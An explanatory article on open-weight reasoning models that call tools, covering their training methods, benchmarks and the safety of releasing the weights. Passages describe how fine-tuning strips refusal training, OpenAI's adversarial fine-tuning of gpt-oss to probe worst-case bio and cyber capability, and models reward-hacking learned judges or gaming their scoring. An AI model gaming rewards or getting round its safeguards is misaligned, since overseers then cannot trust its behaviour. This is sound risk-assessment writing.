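# Open-weight reasoning models that make long chains of tool calls: design, benchmarks and the safety of open release

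## Open weights, reasoning tokens and tool calls

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1. Since then several developers have released open-weight models that reason at length before they answer and call outside tools, such as a search engine or a command line, hundreds or thousands of times in one task. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, and can process around a million tokens of text at once. Since November 2026 anyone has been able to download it from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and run it without Moonshot's involvement.

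The safety of these models needs separate treatment because nobody can recall a model once it is published, and most of the controls a company applies to its own chatbot run on the company's servers and are not part of the released files.

### What a developer publishes

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong, and they come to store whatever the model learns. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card (the developer's description page) for a model released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, each stored in about four bits, or half a byte. Together they take up about 1.4 terabytes, close to the 1.56 terabytes that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported for the download.

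A closed-weight model stays on machines that its developer controls. Users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, ranks models by how much access outsiders have. The scale starts with models that outsiders cannot use at all, followed by models inside a single app, models behind an API, and models that customers can also train further through the API, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. The next level is models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4. At the last two levels, developers also release the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without.

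A downloadable model is not necessarily open source, although people often call it that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most public releases include the weights but not the data or the training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, although they can change the finished one as they please.

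Licences differ too. Kimi K3's generally allows free use, but a business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, including affiliates' revenue, must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight", whereas its model card for the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking called that model "open-source". Licence terms are a weak form of control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

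Once a model's weights are released, users can run it themselves or get access through the developer or another host. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API first, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by November 4. When the K3 weights came out in July, seven companies almost immediately began selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

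### Tokens, context, experts and fine-tuning

Language models work in tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. A model produces one token at a time, and each depends on all the text before it. *Reasoning tokens* are text that a model generates for itself before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. A model without reasoning tokens answered "a sugar cube" and made up a justification. A reasoning model wrote out the clues, tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against them, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra text takes more computation every time someone uses the model, and developers now get much of their improvement from this added computation, a practice known as *test-time scaling*. For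 the models described here, it means more reasoning tokens and more tool calls.

A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. It has to hold the question, the reasoning and the tool results. Kimi K2 Thinking's window is 256,000 tokens, and Kimi K3's is 1,048,576.

Most of these models use a design called *mixture of experts*. Large parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, the experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and activates 16 for each token, along with two that are always on. Developers therefore quote both the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory the model needs, and the number active for each token, which largely determines how much computation that token takes.

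*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already been trained. The first stage of training, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights produced by pre-training, using far less data. Developers use it to teach a model to reason, call tools and refuse certain requests. K3.1 Pro was made this way. Moonshot AI describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, and it has the same number of parameters with different values. Anyone with the weights can do the same on a smaller scale. The Hugging Face page for Kimi K2 Thinking lists 11 models fine-tuned from it.

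### One question, step by step

A *tool call* is a structured request, such as a search or a shell command, that outside software runs and answers. A *thinking agent* is a model trained to alternate reasoning with tool calls until a task is done. The *harness* (some authors write "scaffolding") is the software around the model that runs the calls, returns the results and sets limits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* prints a complete harness in only a few dozen lines of Python, with a question about the weather in Beijing as the example. The same loop can handle simple research. Suppose a user asks whether Kimi K3 or Kimi K2 Thinking uses the larger share of its parameters for each token.

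The harness first sends the model the question and a list of the available tools, here a web search and a Python interpreter. The list gives each tool's name, a sentence on its purpose and the arguments it takes.

The model first generates reasoning tokens to the effect that the total and active parameter counts of both models are needed and should be in the model cards. It then generates a tool call containing the name of the search tool and the query "Kimi K3 total and activated parameters". It stops there, and its output carries a flag indicating that it stopped for a tool call and has not finished.

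At this point the model has only produced text, and no search has run. The harness detects the flag, finds the search function by the name in the call, runs it with the query and gets back a passage with the figures 2.8 trillion and 104 billion. It adds the model's message and this result to the record, with an identifier that links the result to the call, and sends the whole record back to the model.

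With the result in its context, the model writes a little more reasoning (it has the figures for K3 but not for K2 Thinking) and then a second search call. The harness runs that call and appends the answer, 1 trillion and 32 billion.

Next the model writes that it should divide one number by the other in each case, and produces a Python tool call containing a short program. The harness runs the program and returns 0.037 and 0.032. On the following pass the model writes an answer for the user, stating that Kimi K3 uses the larger share, about 3.7% against 3.2%. Because this output contains no tool call, the flag is different, so the harness leaves the loop and the user sees the text. The full record of reasoning, calls and results is called a *trajectory*.

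The model keeps no memory between passes and has only what the harness sends. Moonshot AI demonstrates this for Kimi K3 with a toy conversation in which the user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning and reports the first three. When the user asks for the other two, the model can supply them only if the harness has passed the earlier reasoning back along with the visible answer. Moonshot trained K3 with the earlier reasoning kept in the conversation history and tells users to send the full history back on every turn.

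The record of a task grows with every step, so a long task can exceed the model's context window. In its own web research tests, Moonshot AI allowed Kimi K2 Thinking up to 300 steps with as many as 24,000 reasoning tokens each, or 7.2 million in total, while the model's window holds 256,000. When tool results pushed the record over the limit, the harness hid all earlier tool outputs and continued. Scores on such tests therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

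### Which safeguards survive a download

When a customer runs this loop on a closed-weight model, each pass sends a new request to the developer's servers. The developer can inspect the growing trajectory, block a request or an answer, and close the account. *Service-level safeguards* are filters, monitoring and bans run by whoever hosts the model. *Refusal training*, by contrast, fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests, so its effect is part of the weights and is copied with them.

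Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are released. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
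| Refusal training | In the weights | Comes with every copy, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | At the host | Gone, unless the new host installs its own |
| Monitoring for misuse | At the host | The developer cannot see private use |
| Account bans | At the host | A person running a private copy has no account to lose |
| Repairs to a flawed model | At the host | Reach only those who choose to install them |
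| Withdrawal of the model | At the host | Existing copies go on working |

Refusal training, in the first row, is weaker than it looks because training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. It is harder to teach a model dangerous material it never learned, so some developers filter that material out of the data before training. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, as in the last row, which stops casual users, but others may already have saved it or posted it elsewhere.

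In practice, the distinction between open-weight and closed models is less sharp. A company that hosts an open-weight model can filter and monitor its use as strictly as any closed developer, though customers who dislike this can move to another host. Closed developers that sell fine-tuning through an API have found that customers can use it to remove refusals too. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since serving and fine-tuning them takes a lot of hardware and skill. They add that one such group can remove the safeguards and republish the modified model for everyone else. This is a real concern, although anyone using a 1.56-terabyte model would still need hardware that can run it.

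This lack of outside control also appeals to many users. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the benefits alongside the risks. An organisation can host the model privately, so none of its data goes back to the provider. It can adapt the model to its own work; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. It can also rely on the model staying the same, because no provider can alter or retire the copy its systems depend on.

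Running an open-weight model costs only the computation, and hosted versions are often cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a test run of 100 million tokens would cost about $85 on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 on Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. Prices can therefore differ widely between open-weight models.

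Open weights also help safety research. Some research on how models work internally, including some of AISI's own by its account, requires direct access to the parameters and activations, which an ordinary API does not provide. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open weights benefit society by spreading power more widely and leaving fewer single points of failure.

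Whether a release is worth its risk depends partly on its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds to what is already possible with available models and tools. A related measure is the *capability gap*, the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, defenders can use the closed model to prepare while its host's safeguards are still in force. In mid-2026 AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, based partly on tests on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which testers measure how far a model can carry an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out a weakness in judging releases one at a time by marginal risk, which is that small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

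## How open models learned to reason and use tools, January to August 2025

Open-weight models gained long reasoning and reliable tool use separately. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) reasoned at length but could not call tools. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (July) called tools well but answered without long reasoning. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models (August) did both, but over fairly short runs. All three developers used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

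### DeepSeek-R1 and problems with checkable answers

The usual way to teach reasoning had been *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two objections: imitation limits a model to the level of its examples, and the solutions people write tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them. DeepSeek therefore trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without worked solutions. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic.

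DeepSeek used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it ran the code against test cases. The model earned a second reward for using the tags correctly, but DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. It contrasts this with training chatbots to please human readers, which is a subjective standard. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge because, in long training runs, models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

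Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at every question, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses grew steadily longer as it began to check its work and try alternative methods. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training. In one transcript it stopped halfway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started the derivation again.

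DeepSeek concludes that pre-trained models already have a large potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can bring it out. The starting model matters because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model sometimes produces. V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek also acknowledges that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it says it did not add them deliberately.

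### Group relative policy optimisation

The algorithm behind these results is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced a year earlier. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.) It works as follows:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same question. Because it picks each token partly at random, the answers differ.
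2. A checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm computes an *advantage* for each answer, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated model writes new answers to new questions.

The formula for the advantage is:

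advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25. The right answer's reward is 0.75 above the mean, and each wrong answer's reward is 0.25 below it. The average of the squared differences is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
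|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

A right answer counts for more when fewer answers in the group are right. With one right answer among 16, the group size DeepSeek used, the right one gets about 3.87 and each wrong one about −0.26. If all the answers are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

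Two further terms keep the updates small. One stops rewarding changes to a probability once the ratio of new to old passes a set limit. The other penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

GRPO's main practical advantage is that it needs less memory. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of similar size to predict the eventual reward, and judges each answer against that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this reduces the full sets of weights from three to two. But the model usually has to write many more answers to each question.

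The method also has a flaw that affects how to interpret R1-Zero's growing responses. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* averages each answer's contribution over its tokens. In the example above, each token in a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.00058 if the answer has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. *RL in Name Only* (2025) shows that this encourages short right answers and long wrong ones. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses may come from this bias, so their length is weak evidence of better reasoning, much weaker than the gain in accuracy on AIME. Accuracy and length jumped together at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which suggests that the model used at least some of the extra room.

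### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The resulting model scored only 59.0% on AIME. A round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, brought the score back up to 74.0%. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

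No program can check whether a reply is helpful, so for this last round DeepSeek trained neural networks to judge replies. It used the helpfulness judge only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat replies, it scored 87.6%, up from R1-Zero's 24.7%. Most of the mathematical ability had therefore come from the right-or-wrong reward, and the later stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use.

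DeepSeek also published smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reported that by September 2025 other researchers were trying to apply R1's methods to existing models and to subjects beyond mathematics and coding.

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version, since an environment for practising tool use was "not hard to build". Software engineering was harder to improve because testing a change to a large program takes a long time. DeepSeek had therefore done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek's earlier V3.

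### Reinforcement learning on trajectories with tools

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had already used a few worked examples in the prompt to make models alternate written thoughts with actions, but it limited them to five to seven steps on factual questions because more did not help. Reinforcement learning could train this behaviour into the weights, though it requires some changes when a trajectory contains tool calls.

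The model did not write all of the text in the record. In the previous section's example, the figures 2.8 trillion and 104 billion came from a web page, and the harness pasted them in. If GRPO treated them like any other tokens, a successful run would make the model more likely to write such search results itself. Developers therefore *mask* tool outputs, which means that the model can read them but the update ignores them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the usual rule that reasoning, tool calls and the final answer count towards the update, while tool results and retrieved passages do not. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for masking, that retrieved text reflects none of the model's decisions.

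*Tool-Star* (2025) tested training without the mask, using a 3-billion-parameter model and several tools. The reward quickly collapsed to −1, and the model kept trying to game the scoring. Earlier experiments with a single tool had found otherwise. The paper suggests the results may differ because feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

Credit is also harder to assign. The reward still arrives only at the end, and GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. Suppose only one of four research trajectories ends in the right answer, after 20 tool calls, five of which were useless. All 20 calls, including the useless ones, get an advantage of 1.73. If the model makes 19 sensible calls in another trajectory and then misreads the last result, the whole trajectory gets −0.58. Over many samples, good calls should appear more often in successful runs, and the errors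 should partly cancel out. Longer trajectories need more samples for this to happen, and each sample takes longer to produce.

One alternative is to score every step. Shao and colleagues tried this for mathematics, using a separate network to rate each step of a solution. A token's advantage was the sum of the normalised ratings for its own step and all later ones. This gives more precise feedback, but it again requires a learned judge, which DeepSeek avoided in R1-Zero because of reward hacking. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *TRACE* (2026) describes the final reward as supervising a long series of different decisions without identifying which turns helped. It tries to estimate credit at each tool call while keeping the checkable final answer.

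In mid-2025, the runs of tool calls in published research were short. *Agent-as-Tool* (2025), for example, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on runs of at most 10 rounds. The score depended on how closely the final answer matched the correct one, with a penalty of 2 for an answer in the wrong format.

### Kimi K2's synthetic tools and simulated users

Moonshot AI had few training examples of long tasks done with tools, because people rarely record such tasks in full. Connecting a model in training to thousands of real services would be expensive and raise privacy problems. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the company generated examples instead.

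Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, a code-sharing site. These tools followed the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A language model then generated over 20,000 more. It started from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control, divided each into specific applications and wrote tools for each application, giving every tool a description and a defined interface. Moonshot next created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools. Every agent received tasks, each with a rubric listing what counted as success, which tools the agent was expected to use and what to check along the way.

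Other language models acted as users with different personalities and writing styles. Another program simulated the tools and tracked the effects of each call. If an agent bought shares through an imaginary trading tool, for instance, a later query about the account would show the purchase. The simulator also occasionally produced failures and odd results so that the agents had to recover from them. A model then judged each trajectory against its rubric and discarded those that failed. Moonshot used the tens of thousands that remained for supervised fine-tuning.

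The weak point is the accuracy of the simulation. *SynthTools* (2025), a separate project, checked 698 replies from its own simulated tools and found 97% of them correct. That is good for a single call, but if errors were independent, only about 54% of 20-call trajectories and about 5% of 100-call trajectories would be free of them.

Simulated users make mistakes as well. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated phone customer said a picture message had gone through, although the last check had shown a failure. Judging models can miss such errors. In 54 of the benchmark's trajectories, the simulated user left out an action that the task required, and 23 of those still passed every criterion the judging model applied. These projects did not test Moonshot's simulators, but Moonshot also acknowledges that simulation has limits, and for coding it used real, isolated computers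 that ran the agent's programs and reported whether the tests passed.

Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. For software engineering, it turned problem reports and proposed fixes from GitHub into exercises with automatic tests, on a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated computers at once. For mathematics and logic, it picked problems of moderate difficulty, because a model learns little from very easy or very hard ones. Where no program could check the result, as in creative writing, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written rubrics. Moonshot kept retraining K2 as a judge on tasks with checkable answers to keep its judgments accurate. It also added a check for replies in which K2 falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

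The algorithm is a close relative of GRPO. It too samples a group of answers and subtracts the mean reward, but it does not divide by the standard deviation, so the four answers in the earlier example would get 0.75 and −0.25. The loss for each answer is

(reward − group mean − τ × log(new probability ÷ old probability))²

The loss is smallest when the logarithm of an answer's probability changes by the answer's advantage divided by τ. A larger τ therefore makes the changes smaller.

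During training on long tasks, processors sat idle while waiting for a tool to respond, so Moonshot ran many trajectories side by side. A few very long trajectories could hold up all the others, so the system paused them and resumed them in the next round of training.

Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot discouraged long answers. It set a token budget for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it, because outside reasoning tasks the benefits of longer answers often did not justify the extra tokens. The resulting model, K2, was concise and went straight to using tools. In an example from Kimi's announcement, K2 developed a Minecraft program by running tests, reading the logs when the tests failed and changing the code until they passed.

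On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Moonshot reported that K2 scored 51.8% when it wrote a single fix without running any tests, and 65.8% when it could use a command line and an editor. In the second setting, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5%, and DeepSeek's V3, which lacks R1's reasoning, scored 38.8%. All these models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the comparison doesn't show what closed reasoning models could do at the time.

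### Tool calls inside the reasoning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, both much smaller than K2. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active for each token, and fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains the training in less detail than the two Chinese reports. It says that OpenAI used reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, its closed reasoning model, and that this training taught the models both to reason and to use tools.

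OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a format called *harmony*, which labels each message with a channel. Reasoning goes in the "analysis" channel, calls to a developer's functions in "commentary", and the text for the user in "final". A model can reason, make a call, read the result and go back to reasoning before showing the user a final answer. DeepSeek-R1's template allowed only one block of reasoning followed by one answer.

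The format also ranks the sources of instructions. The system message comes first, followed by the developer, the user, the model itself and the tools. The tools' low rank matters because a web page they retrieve can contain text that looks like a command.

OpenAI trained the models to use a browser that can search and open pages, a Python notebook that remembers earlier results, and any functions a developer describes. They can also work without tools. A line in the system message sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and OpenAI published a basic harness for each kind of tool. (Before the release it also tried to fine-tune the larger model for harmful uses, as the next section describes.)

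The scores for gpt-oss-120b show how effort and tools combine:

| Test | Low effort, no tools | Low effort, tools | High effort, no tools | High effort, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 50.4% | 72.9% | 92.5% | 97.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1% | 68.1% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.2% | 9.1% | 14.9% | 19.0% |

In mathematics, tools made up for about half of what was lost by reasoning less at the low setting, but they made hardly any difference on the science questions. At low effort, tools reduced gpt-oss-20b's rating in programming contests from 1366 to 1251. A model evidently has to reason well enough to use a tool's output.

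### Limits in August 2025

At the end of August, different open models still led in reasoning and in practical software work. On AIME 2024 without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 95.8%, R1 79.8% and K2 69.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, K2 led with 65.8%, ahead of gpt-oss-120b with 62.4% and R1 with 49.2%. Small differences mean little because the developers ran these tests themselves with their own settings.

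K2 had trouble with tasks that required both reasoning and tool use. Moonshot found that on hard reasoning problems, or when tool descriptions were unclear, the model could generate so many tokens that its output was cut off or a tool call was left incomplete. Moonshot limited output to 8,192 tokens in most of its tests.

Gpt-oss came closer to a thinking agent, but its context window of 131,072 tokens left little room for a long task. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b used more than 20,000 reasoning tokens on an average AIME problem. Six stretches of reasoning that long would nearly fill the window, even without any tool results. OpenAI also told users to delete the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, whereas Moonshot later trained Kimi K3 to keep it.

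A task with several hundred tool calls would need short enough reasoning at each step, a way to handle a record longer than the context window, and training that still works when one reward covers hundreds of decisions. In November 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking for tasks of that length.

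## The first tests of what released weights can be turned into, August to October 2025

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as possible, and measured how dangerous it became. Until then, developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Also in August, another group published models trained on very little text about dangerous biology, and tested whether an attacker could teach them the subject afterwards. In September, a US government centre measured how easily a stranger could take control of agents built on DeepSeek's models.

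### Why a test of the shipped model understates the risk

One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about how someone might create a biological threat. Gpt-oss as released scores about 0% because its training makes it refuse to answer, but anyone with the weights can undo that training. OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing and to do well at biology, and the copy scored above 20%, the company's rough estimate of expert performance. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say the key flaw in earlier safety reports on open-weight models is that they covered only the released version.

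Removing refusals exposes abilities a model already has. An attacker can also add to those abilities by training the model on a harmful subject, or by giving it a browser and a better harness. If testers only send prompts and read the answers, they get a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess what a well-resourced group could do with the weights, and to require tests with hostile fine-tuning before an open release. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise its use.

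Many people remove the safeguards from released models. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" (meaning with refusals removed) returns about 7,000 models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach what it calls "High" capability, either in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. A model is High in biology if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. It left out AI self-improvement, a third danger it tracks, because its models were not close to High there and some extra fine-tuning was unlikely to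 change that.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's role and used its own best training methods. It gave the model an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

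OpenAI then trained the model separately for each field. For biology, the model answered specialist questions, alternating between reasoning and web browsing. For cybersecurity, it used a command line on an isolated machine to solve capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the player typically breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string. OpenAI trained it on 264 of these, kept the professional-level ones for the final test, and blocked websites that had published solutions. The paper describes the training only in outline, and OpenAI did not release the modified weights.

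In biology, OpenAI compared the result with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI also compared the result with a version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse. It had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 should also be below High.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
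|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

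The extra training barely improved gpt-oss at cybersecurity. Its scores on the professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, four of them easy, and no model succeeded on any of them without hints. gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so refusals did not explain its low scores. It had a browser but did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures could happen to an agent in any field. It wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches.

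OpenAI estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as shipped. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

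The test may well understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their harness simple, and that they did not try to restore the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. The comparison with other open-weight models, however, may overstate how much gpt-oss added to what such models could already do, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own. R1-0528 or Kimi K2 might have gained as much from the same fine-tuning.

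In biology, being weaker than o3 also gives only limited reassurance. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and points out that o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests. A month before gpt-oss, OpenAI had released another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, and decided to treat it as High. The cybersecurity result had a wider margin but was likely to become outdated sooner, because the model failed mainly at managing time and tools over a long task, and developers of thinking agents went on to train those skills.

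METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI answered that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR conducted the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

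Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI made its decision under internal rules and without external oversight. Outsiders examined the method but could only advise. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

### The marginal-risk argument and its main objection

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. The approach comes largely from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their procedure. An assessor specifies a threat, then works out how much of that risk exists without open models and what defences are already in place. The assessor then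 looks for evidence of added harm, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the existing research insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

If attackers can already download a model that is nearly as good, withholding the new one prevents little harm and denies everyone else its benefits. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts that attention to marginal risk keeps precautions in proportion. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and their probability is very uncertain. The commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), on the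 site AI Frontiers, argues more strongly for openness, warning that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism".

The main objection is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, the best open-weight model scores 50, and developers count an increase of 5 points or less as small. Each new release scores 4 points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the eighth release scores 82. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that developers must not justify an open release by comparing it with the previous one.

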